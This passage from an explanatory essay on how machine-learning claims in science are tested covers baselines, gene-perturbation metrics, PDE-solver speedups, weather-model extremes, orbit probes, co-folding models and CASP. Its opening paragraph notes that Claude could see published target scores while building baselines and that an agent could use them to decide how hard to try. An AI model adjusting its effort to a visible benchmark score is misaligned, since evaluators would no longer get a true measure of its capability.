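The other 23 of the 180 attempts crashed before making any predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. A more worrying fault is that Claude could read the published model's score in the instructions for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The score reveals none of the test answers, but an agent could use it to judge how hard to try. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, Claude worked without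 those instructions. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper, with the reported scores masked, and 0.82 with only the data, so seeing the score was probably not the main reason for the strong results. Claude may also have come across the papers or datasets during training.

All 36 studies had made their data public. Studies that keep their data private might do better or worse, so the 12 ties and losses don't imply that a third of all such studies would fail to beat a simple method. Ellington and colleagues also used the published scores for the deep models instead of rerunning them.

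A high strength can also hide a difference that matters in practice. On a task about the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's typical error was 11.2 and the deep model's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 0.95 would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the deep model's, so a chemist who needs precise energies would still want the deep model. The original errors are worth checking as well as the ratio.

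### Gene perturbation and the choice of measure

Biologists can switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't test every combination of genes in the laboratory, so a model that predicted the results would save a lot of work. Several groups have built foundation models to do this. These are large neural networks trained first on data from millions of cells, then on a particular task.

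Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep models with simple baselines. One test used data from human cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. One baseline, the additive one, sums the separate effects of the two genes. If increasing gene A's activity raises a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and increasing gene B's lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. Every deep model made larger errors than this baseline, which doesn't use the training data on pairs.

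The additive baseline cannot predict the most interesting cases, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. But none of the deep models found these interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change. In another test, on single genes absent from the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat a small linear model or the average of the training responses. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so they are less likely to have misused the models. However, they tested only four datasets.

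The main rebuttal is that the scoring rule can hide a model's advantage. Suppose that switching off one gene changes 10 of 1,000 others by one unit each. A baseline that predicts no change misses all ten, so its total squared error is 10. A model that predicts all ten changes but is off by 0.1 on every gene has a total squared error of 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. The two tie, although only the model identifies the genes that respond. Mejia, Miller and colleagues call this problem signal dilution in *Diversity by Design* (2025). They also found that a prediction can score well on a common correlation measure by capturing what all the altered cells share, even if it contains nothing specific to the gene that was switched off.

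One proposal is to give more weight to the genes whose response is specific to each perturbation, and to test every measure on two controls: the average of all the altered cells, which should score badly, and a prediction made from half of the cells in an experiment, which should score well on the other half. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) applied 13 measures to 14 datasets. On the measures that separated good controls from bad ones, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline too.

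The rebuttal is partly right, because a measure that barely separates a good prediction from an average one can't show that a model has learned nothing. But it doesn't fully explain the failure on pairs, where Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they scored only the genes that changed most. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that this second measure is also flawed, because it leaves out the genes that should have stayed the same.

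More data may matter as much as a better measure. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. Three of the researchers also worked on the study of automatic baselines. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the dataset with the gene pairs. But some clearly helped on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the training average and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

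The strongest of these models drew on existing knowledge of genes, especially of which proteins interact. To make a prediction, Cole and colleagues averaged the known responses of the most similar genes, and more elaborate methods did no better. A complex model was therefore useful for finding similar genes, but averaging was enough to predict the response.

The dispute continues. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) reported that a linear baseline still beat every deep model it tested on one widely used dataset. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reported that the models it examined predict well when a response resembles one from training and poorly otherwise, much like the co-folding models in drug design. Good evidence supports the claim that knowledge about genes improves predictions when there are enough data, but it is still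 an overclaim to say that these models can replace experiments nobody has done.

### A thousand times faster than what?

In physics and engineering, developers often promise speed more than accuracy. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity change across space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and advances the solution in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

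If a solver for two-dimensional flow uses cells ten times as wide, it needs 10 × 10 = 100 times fewer of them. It can also take time steps ten times as long, because the flow usually must not cross more than about one cell per step. The calculation is therefore about 100 × 10 = 1,000 times faster. In a common type of solver, the error grows with the square of the cell width, so an error of 0.01% becomes 1%.

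Now suppose a neural network imitates the fine-grid solver with an error of 1% and runs 1,000 times faster. Its developers can truthfully report a 1,000-fold speedup, but they could get the same speedup at the same accuracy by running the old solver on the coarse grid, which needs no training.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often published claims have this kind of fault. They found 358 candidate papers by searching the publications of 258 researchers in the field and every paper that cited either of two key articles. They kept the 82 that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

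McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 papers by two rules: the comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. Sixty papers, or 79%, broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a rule, they counted it as met. They also wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six of the replies disagreed with their judgement, and they changed a few entries as a result.

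They also repeated the comparisons in ten papers with a stronger baseline. Four of the results were:

| Problem and new method | Published result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, solver with learned parts | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A substance carried along a line, DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
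| Poisson's equation in two dimensions, neural network | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard method did better in seven of the ten cases. The Fourier neural operator still outperformed the standard solver, but it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Their comparisons do show that large differences in performance were missed because the baselines were weak, and that some of the field's best-known results depended on those baselines.

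### The failures that nobody publishes

Published comparisons also overrepresent successes. McGreivy and Hakim examined 232 abstracts that reported machine-learning results, mostly on related problems. In 220 (95%), all the results were positive. The other 12 mentioned both successes and failures.

Good methods could explain this pattern, so McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 papers on a method known to be slow, physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN represents the solution of an equation as a network, and training adjusts the network until it roughly satisfies the equation. For ordinary simulations, this can take hours or days, while a standard solver takes seconds or minutes. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts (8%) compared the method's speed with a standard solver's, versus 61 of the 76 abstracts (80%) from papers that claimed an advantage. Only 7 of the 60 PINN papers mentioned the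 comparison anywhere.

Part of this gap may be innocent, since researchers may not bother to report what everyone in their field already knows. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof. Still, a newcomer who read those papers would not learn the method's main drawback.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes trying a PINN as a doctoral student on a very simple equation from plasma physics and getting an answer that looked nothing like the exact solution. After long tuning, the PINN solved that equation, but it failed on slightly harder ones. A friend at another university had also failed with PINNs. McGreivy presented the failures only on a poster at an obscure conference, so few other researchers heard of them.

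Selective reporting can make a method look successful even if nobody lies. Suppose a new method beats the standard solver on one equation in five. A team that tries five unrelated equations has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one win. If the team publishes only its wins, a reader will think the method usually works. A paper is more convincing if it lists every problem the researchers tried, including those where the simpler method won.

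### First on average

Many papers call their model "state of the art", meaning the best so far, often because it has the highest average score over several datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that this average shows much less than readers assume. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one dataset and loses by 1 point on each of four others. Its average lead is (10 − 4) / 5 = 1.2 points, so it ranks first despite losing on 80% of the datasets. It would fall behind if the organisers dropped the one it won.

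Oh applied three tests to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, which covered language, images, speech, video, tables and forecasts over time. The first test compares the average lead with how much the lead varies between datasets. If δ is the lead on one dataset, the effect size is

d = (average of δ) / (standard deviation of δ)

and it should exceed 0.2. The winner should also win on more than 60% of the datasets, and reversing the order should require removing more than 20% of them. In the example, d is about 0.24, so model A passes the test of size but fails the other two.

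In just over half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one test. This share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a language-model benchmark covering 57 subjects, to 75% on a set of forecasting tasks scored by squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one unusual dataset can decide the ranking. On the MMLU leaderboard, the top two models were 0.08% apart.

The thresholds are partly a matter of taste, and requiring a model to pass all three tests makes failure more likely. A model that fails one may still be the best choice for someone whose work resembles the whole mix of datasets. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models and objects only to the broader claim. "Lowest average error on these eight datasets" is accurate without further experiments, but "state of the art" suggests that a model usually wins, and by a margin that matters. A reader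 can check how often it wins by counting in the paper's table, though the margins may still be too small to rule out luck, as Christodoulou and colleagues found in medical imaging.

### Reasons to keep the complex model

A complex model can still be useful if it only matches a simple one on accuracy. A network can work from the raw data, while a simple model may need an expert to choose the right measurements. One network may also replace many separate models. And scientists may discover a simple rule they had overlooked by studying a network, as in the aftershock case. But each of these benefits is a separate claim from higher accuracy and needs its own evidence.

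Speed can justify a network that someone will use often enough. McGreivy and Hakim give a formula for the number of runs N at which it starts to save time. If generating the training data takes time D, training takes time T, and the network is s times as fast as a standard solver that needs time t at the same accuracy, then

N = (D + T) / [t(1 − 1/s)]

Suppose the solver takes one minute per run, the network is seven times as fast, and preparing the network takes 100 hours. The network breaks even after 7,000 runs. An engineer who tests 50,000 designs would save about 600 hours, while one who tests 500 would lose more than 90 hours.

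McGreivy reports that Johannes Brandstetter, a co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, thinks machine learning may do better in complex industrial applications. The review can't be used to test this, because it covered only equations related to fluids and left out many complicated cases. The view is plausible, since standard solvers are harder to apply to complicated shapes and mixtures of materials. But outsiders also find it hardest to tell whether a baseline is strong in those cases. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google reached conclusions similar to McGreivy and Hakim's, moved on to weather and climate, where machine learning seemed more promising.

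### Shared tests with hidden answers

Researchers who choose their own datasets, measures and baselines have many chances to favour their own method, even with good intentions. A shared test removes most of those choices. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, offers one for models of systems that change over time. The test includes two standard chaotic systems and records of sea surface temperature. Researchers submit their predictions, and the organisers score them against hidden answers.

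Each method gets 12 scores, which cover short and long forecasts, noisy data, small amounts of data and conditions outside the training range. The separate scores show when a method forecasts well from clean data but fails on noisy data, which an average could obscure. The organisers also display how many times each team has submitted, because a team that submits enough versions can climb the ranking by luck.

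A hidden test can show that the winner beats a well-tuned standard method only if someone enters one. Accuracy scores also don't show how long each method takes to train and run, so a claim about speed needs a separate comparison. And teams may never submit the methods that failed in their own trials. To address this, McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and, before anyone knows the result, agrees to publish the study. The researchers can then publish even if the simple method wins, so they have less reason to choose a weak baseline.

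## Does it obey known laws outside its training data?

A model can outperform others in a fair comparison and still fail on a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of swings of a one-metre pendulum, all of up to 10 degrees from the vertical, to predict how long the pendulum takes to swing out and back. The time hardly varies over that range, so a network that always outputs 2.01 seconds is right to within about 0.2%, and one that had learned the full law of the pendulum would score about the same. More tests with small swings would not distinguish the two networks, but a release at 90 degrees would, because the true time is then 2.37 seconds.

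A tester who knows a law can choose inputs that show whether a model obeys it outside its training data. The time a pendulum takes to swing grows without limit as the release angle approaches 180 degrees, where the pendulum is almost balanced upside down, so the tester can ask the model for the times at 120, 150 and 179 degrees and check that they rise steeply. This works only if theory determines the answer, the input contains what a model needs to find it, and a model that had merely copied its training data would answer differently. A failure shows that the model's reliable range does not extend to the test. A pass shows that the output follows the law in that case, whatever happens inside the network.

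### Forecasting without the equations

Researchers have run many tests of this kind on weather models. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A learned model replaces the equations with a network f, which takes the state of the whole atmosphere x and returns the state a little later:

x(t + Δt) = f(x(t))

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned weather models usually work. The network predicts the weather one step ahead, often 6 to 24 hours, and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as its next input. Its training examples come from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models contain no equations of motion, but they learn from data that a physics-based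 model helped to produce.

Forecasters often score a single forecast by its squared error. Many weather services also issue an ensemble, a set of forecasts (its members) that covers the likely outcomes, and score it with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two random ensemble members, and a lower score is better. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 32°C or 40°C, with equal probability. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 36°C, so a network trained on squared error will smooth away the extremes even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. That forecast is never right and scores 4 either way, while an ensemble with half its members at 32°C and half at 40°C scores 4 − ½ × 4 = 2.

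The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added a learned model, AIFS, to its routine service in February 2025, and an ensemble version that July. Both run alongside the centre's physics-based system and start from the same estimate of the current weather, which that system helps to produce. Each day's forecasts test the models on weather that hasn't happened yet, and ECMWF has reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned models beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. These results are strong evidence about everyday weather but weaker evidence about rare events, because something that happens on one day in a thousand hardly changes an average.

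### Four artificial disturbances

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave a learned model weather that has never occurred. They used Pangu-Weather, which researchers at Huawei had trained on the years 1979 to 2017. The starting point was the average weather of a whole season, x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The model would normally drift away from this average, so at each step they subtracted the drift:

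x(t + 1) = f(x(t)) − [f(x̄) − x̄]

The average now changes only in response to disturbances that the experimenters add. In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards from its source. The experimenters had expected the effects to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented that.

| Disturbance | What theory and observation suggest | What the model produced |
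|---|---|---|
| Steady, weak heating in the tropics | A known wind pattern nearby, and waves that travel to higher latitudes | Both, with the waves growing over 20 days |
| A dip in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific | Storms with fronts, and further storms up and down the jet | All of these, including the small storms known as polar lows |
| Low pressure at one height, with no wind | Air flows inwards, then turns until it circles the low | Nearly complete turning within 6 hours |
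| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | Hurricanes from lows deeper than about 5 hectopascals, and decay in dry air |

The third experiment is the hardest to explain as copying from training data, because real weather outside the deep tropics rarely has a pressure dip without matching winds. After one hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it was moving at about 10 metres per second and turning clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. By six hours, it was blowing almost along the lines of equal pressure.

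Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and did not run a physics-based model for comparison, so their results are stronger evidence for the kind of response than for its size. They propose using such machine-learning models to try many ideas quickly, then testing the most promising ones with a physics-based model.

### The missing butterfly effect

Pangu-Weather failed a different test, which was to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. In the real atmosphere, these errors start in thunderstorms and spread to ever larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits forecasts of particular days to about two weeks ahead, however good the measurements. In a pilot study, Selz and Craig (2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*) started several Pangu-Weather forecasts from almost identical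 conditions and found that the differences between them grew only slowly.

Selz and Craig (*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, 2026) extended the test to six learned models, including a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air flow. They cut the usual uncertainty in the starting conditions to a thousandth of its size and compared the models with ICON, a physics-based model. In ICON's most detailed version, the variance of the winds across the ensemble grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no such rapid growth. If these two models were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, whereas the ICON results imply a limit of 12 to 13 days.

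Some of the other models did show fast early growth and would have passed a check of growth rate alone. Selz and Craig checked six signs, including whether the differences first grew where it was raining. None of the models passed that check. The growth came from numerical noise, and in two of the models it vanished when the same program ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

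This failure probably matters little for daily forecasts. Their starting errors are about a thousand times larger than those in the test, and errors of that size grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. But anyone who used a learned model to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted would get the wrong answer.

The missing physics may even help. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the traces of earlier states and a physics-based model becomes unstable when run in reverse. Yet a network trained on reanalysis "predicted" the weather with skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The researchers suggest this works because the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale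 weather without the errors that grow from them.

To test this, they trained 12 networks of identical design on a simple chaotic system with slow and fast variables, and varied how much of the fast detail each one received. The networks with all the detail reproduced the rapid error growth and could no longer run backwards, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps, showed a similar trade-off. The network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The one with 1-hour steps showed something like the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled, because a network with 1-hour steps has to run 24 times as often and has more chances to add errors of its own.

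### Storms and heat beyond the record

Warnings matter most when the weather is worse than anything on record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a weather model called FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions with and without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, then tested each version on real Category 5 storms from later years. All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. A version trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin had some success in that basin, apparently because it had learned from storms in other basins. A model may therefore be able to forecast extreme weather that is new to one region if its training data includes similar weather elsewhere, but it may fail on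 a storm stronger than any in that data.

Researchers disagree more sharply about record heat. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world and found that learned models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that such comparisons mix two kinds of forecast. A learned model trained on squared error gives an average of the possible outcomes, like the 36°C above, while a single physics-based run gives one possible outcome, which may be extreme. Looking only at days when a record was broken also favours forecasts that tend to be too hot, since a forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one.

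Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, for all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. The second column below gives the improvement over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken. The third gives the share of records that were hotter than any ensemble member predicted, for forecasts up to five days ahead.

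| Ensemble | Better at predicting records by | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen, learned | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2, learned | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected ensemble missed few records partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred only 72% as often as it forecast, compared with 97% for WeatherNext2. The uncorrected ensemble predicted too few records, which occurred 48% more often than it forecast.

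This is good evidence that learned models can handle record heat, and the result held against measurements from weather stations. It covers only one year and one kind of extreme, so it doesn't refute earlier findings that learned models underestimate the strongest winds in storms. It doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result either, because a record temperature in London can be ordinary for July in Madrid, and the models had trained on data from Madrid. Zhang and colleagues' warning still applies to relying on a single forecast from a model trained to minimize squared error.

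### The planets again

Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but its answers about force followed five different formulas, none of them Newton's. They also had a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. If the network works from the quantities in Newton's theory (masses, positions and velocities), its inductive bias should reflect them when it learns something new from a few examples.

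The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the Newtonian quantities as the correct output. They retrained the network briefly on each and looked at its predictions for other orbits. Two orbits in nearly the same Newtonian state should get nearly the same prediction after every retraining, and two in very different states usually should not, but the network often did the reverse.

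Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only as much as their task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the boards it drew still allowed the correct set of next moves.

One objection to the orbit test is that its input may not contain enough information to determine the force. A planet's path depends on the mass of its sun but hardly on its own mass, whereas the force on it depends on both, so the path alone can't determine the force. The comparison model that did find Newton's law was given the masses, so its success shows that the formula search works, but not that the orbits contain enough information. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection. For the force formulas, they supplied two true forces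 from every test orbit, which is enough to determine the unknown masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion provides information about the other. The probe still gave poor results. The force formula now decreased with distance, but exponentially rather than as the inverse square.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) also object that the network was unnecessarily handicapped. They point out that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't find a law that depends on distance if it can't measure distance. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, added noise during training to keep long predictions stable, and varied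 how many past positions each network could use.

When a network was given 100 past positions of a planet, its internal values closely matched the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's description. The internal values of a network given only two positions matched the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they give the planet's location and velocity. The network given 100 positions predicted better because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than the last two points.

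This reply shows that the failure comes from one design, not from networks in general. It is less convincing evidence that a network can discover Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and they knew to look for forces inside the network. Every orbit in their data also had the same sun, so the network didn't need to calculate a mass. Finding a quantity among a network's internal values also doesn't show that the network uses it. A direct test would be to add a second large planet, which would pull the first one off its ellipse, so a network that only continued ellipses would predict the wrong path.

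### A binding site that should no longer bind

A similar test in chemistry used the co-folding models that kept placing drugs in ruined binding sites. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) started with CDK2, a human protein that binds the small molecule ATP. Besides the swaps for the smallest amino acid and for a bulky one, they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with ones of opposite size and chemistry. They gave the altered proteins to four models, including AlphaFold 3, then ran physics-based simulations of the same proteins to check that binding should fail.

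In the simulations, ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the natural protein and 42% of the time with the smallest amino acids, so it was reasonable to predict that it would stay in place with the smallest ones. It never stayed bound with the bulky or opposite amino acids. Yet two of the models put ATP entirely inside the site when bulky amino acids filled the space, and all four kept it in the site with the opposite ones. The simulations are approximations and nobody measured the binding in a laboratory, but it is hard to see how ATP could fit in a pocket occupied by 11 large rings.

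The fault was not limited to CDK2. Masters and colleagues made the same changes to 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. When the model had placed the molecule correctly in the natural protein, it left the molecule in the same position more than half the time after each kind of change. The fault persisted among predictions with confidence scores above 80. In this group, 78% of predictions for natural proteins matched the measured position, as did 42% to 52% of those for proteins with disrupted sites.

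The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers added chemical groups one by one to a sugar that binds another protein, AlphaFold 3 and one other model gradually moved the sugar out of the protein's pocket, while a third still put it close to the original site after the last addition. Chai-1 moved it out after the first addition, but this isn't evidence that the model had learned the chemistry, because in simulations the sugar was still bound 81% of the time at that stage.

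The input is a likely cause. Most of these models look up related proteins and known structures before making a prediction. Changing about a dozen amino acids usually leaves the list of related proteins the same, so much of the model's input still describes the original protein. The experiment therefore shows that the whole tool, including its look-up step, doesn't follow the physics of binding. It can't show how well the network would do with better inputs.

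### How much mechanism does a user need?

One view is that a tool only needs to predict well on the cases its users will give it. The weather results support this. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble follows the laws of motion more closely than WeatherNext2, but it missed far more heat records in 2022. Networks with more realistic error growth also made worse forecasts. Similarly, the orbit network that encoded forces predicted less accurately than the one that encoded ellipses. If we required correct physics everywhere, we would have to reject some of the best forecasting tools.

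The opposing view is that no one should trust a tool on new kinds of cases unless it respects the mechanism. Liu and colleagues call accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that only a model of the mechanism can be reliable far from its training data. Sun and colleagues' cyclone study is the best evidence for this view, because ordinary scores did not reveal the failure.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to learning from a neural network is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to describe, rather than the network's opacity. A network that classifies skin lesions has plenty of this evidence, because doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, while Wang and Kosinski's model of faces and sexual orientation has very little. On her account, Hakim and Masanam's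 disturbance tests are useful because they supply some of this evidence for Pangu-Weather, even though nobody can read the laws of motion from its parameters.

Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity also matters less when a network only suggests an idea and scientists then establish it by other means. This fits some uses of protein models well. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites earlier work on AlphaFold 2, whose structures had seemed worse than measured ones for predicting how known drugs bind. When chemists searched for new binding molecules, they found about as many with AlphaFold 2's structures as with measured ones, and of similar quality. Laboratory tests showed which molecules worked, so errors in the model wasted time but did not produce false discoveries.

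The same kind of model would be a poor choice for predicting drug resistance. Tumours and viruses often become resistant through a mutation that changes the binding site, and predicting whether a drug will still bind after such a mutation is very close to the task that Masters and colleagues' models failed. Physics-based simulations or laboratory tests are safer for this purpose, even though the co-folding models have better average scores.

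A long record of accurate forecasts is enough to trust a weather model for tomorrow's temperature, but not for the kind of storm studied in *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026). The paper searches for small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes that would have turned them into disasters nobody has seen. In one case, the changes sent Hurricane Fiona of 2022 along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in 2012, and gave it a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. The paper suggests that planners and insurers could use such storms. But the search may also find starting conditions that produce a disaster only because of errors in the model, so a planner should want a physics-based model to produce a similar storm from the same start.

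Climate projections depend most on getting the mechanism right, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2080. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simple learned models with some variables missing have failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside push, which is what greenhouse gases give the climate. Developers can train a model on cooler years and test it on the warmest ones, or test it on simulations of a hotter world. But the warmest years cover only a small part of the warming the model must predict, and the simulations are only as good as their physics.

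## Blind contests, outside trials and routine use

Many predictions can be checked within weeks or months, unlike those about the climate in 2080. In those cases, a tester can require developers to submit their predictions before the answers exist. The developers then can't tune the model to the answers, drop awkward cases or switch to a more favorable scoring rule, and the answers can't leak into the training data.

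Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each right 70% of the time in the long run, and tries them all on 100 test cases. Luck typically shifts each score by four or five points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of them will score about 78%, and the team may well publish that figure in good faith. If the team had to choose one version before seeing any answers, that version's expected score would be 70%.

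Blind contests can still give misleading results. The organisers may choose unusual cases, the reference standard may be wrong, and if hundreds of teams enter, the top team may have won partly by luck.

### From held-out data to routine use

The table ranks six kinds of test by how close each comes to showing that people are better off with the tool than without it.

| Test | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
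|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Cases the model did not train on | The developers hold the answers, and every case comes from the same source |
| External validation | Cases from other places, instruments, people or times | The answers already exist, so researchers can choose which results to report |
| Blind contest | Predictions fixed in advance, outside judges, rivals on the same cases | The organisers choose the cases, and nobody acts on the predictions |
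| Prospective study | New cases as they arrive, under working conditions | Without a comparison group, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
| Randomised trial | A comparison group that differs only by chance | The result covers one version of the tool, in the places that took part |
| Monitored routine use | Every kind of case, for as long as people use the tool | There is rarely a fair comparison group |

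The order is only a guide, and not every tool needs every test. A program that predicts protein shapes only has to get the shapes right, so a blind contest is nearly enough. Weather services get a prospective test every day. A tool that changes how doctors treat people needs a randomised trial, because correct predictions don't guarantee better treatment. Monitoring comes last because it can reveal faults that appear years later, but it can't replace a trial.

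### How CASP keeps its answers secret

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, is a contest in predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the judges in 2020, explain why it began. In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid progress that practical results didn't match, and some of them may have already known the structures they claimed to predict.

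For each round, laboratories that are about to finish measuring a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence. Under CASP's call for targets, they must not publish a paper or preprint on the structure, present it at a conference or release it in the public archive until the teams have finished their predictions. Teams typically get three weeks for each protein, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The judges see group numbers instead of names, and CASP (2026) bars them from competing in any part they assess.

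The main score, GDT_TS, comes from laying the predicted structure over the measured one and checking one carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart. If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is 82. A loose tail in the wrong place lowers the score by only a few points, whereas it could make an average of squared distances much larger. As a rough scale, Lupas and colleagues give about 20 for a largely random model, 50 for one with the right overall fold, and above 95 for one as accurate as an experimental structure.

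The early rounds were discouraging. After the second, in 1996, one judge joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Progress nearly stopped between 2002 and 2016. The later success is easier to believe because methods had failed the same kind of test for more than 20 years.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round and led by too much, across some 90 proteins, for luck to explain. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best rival model scored below 60. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* compares it with the 145 other entries by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average on a protein. AlphaFold 2's z-scores totaled 244.0 and the runner-up's 92.1. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses a different score, with a maximum of 1, on which AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 and the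 next group 0.74. On the 23 proteins that other methods could not model from a known relative, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61.

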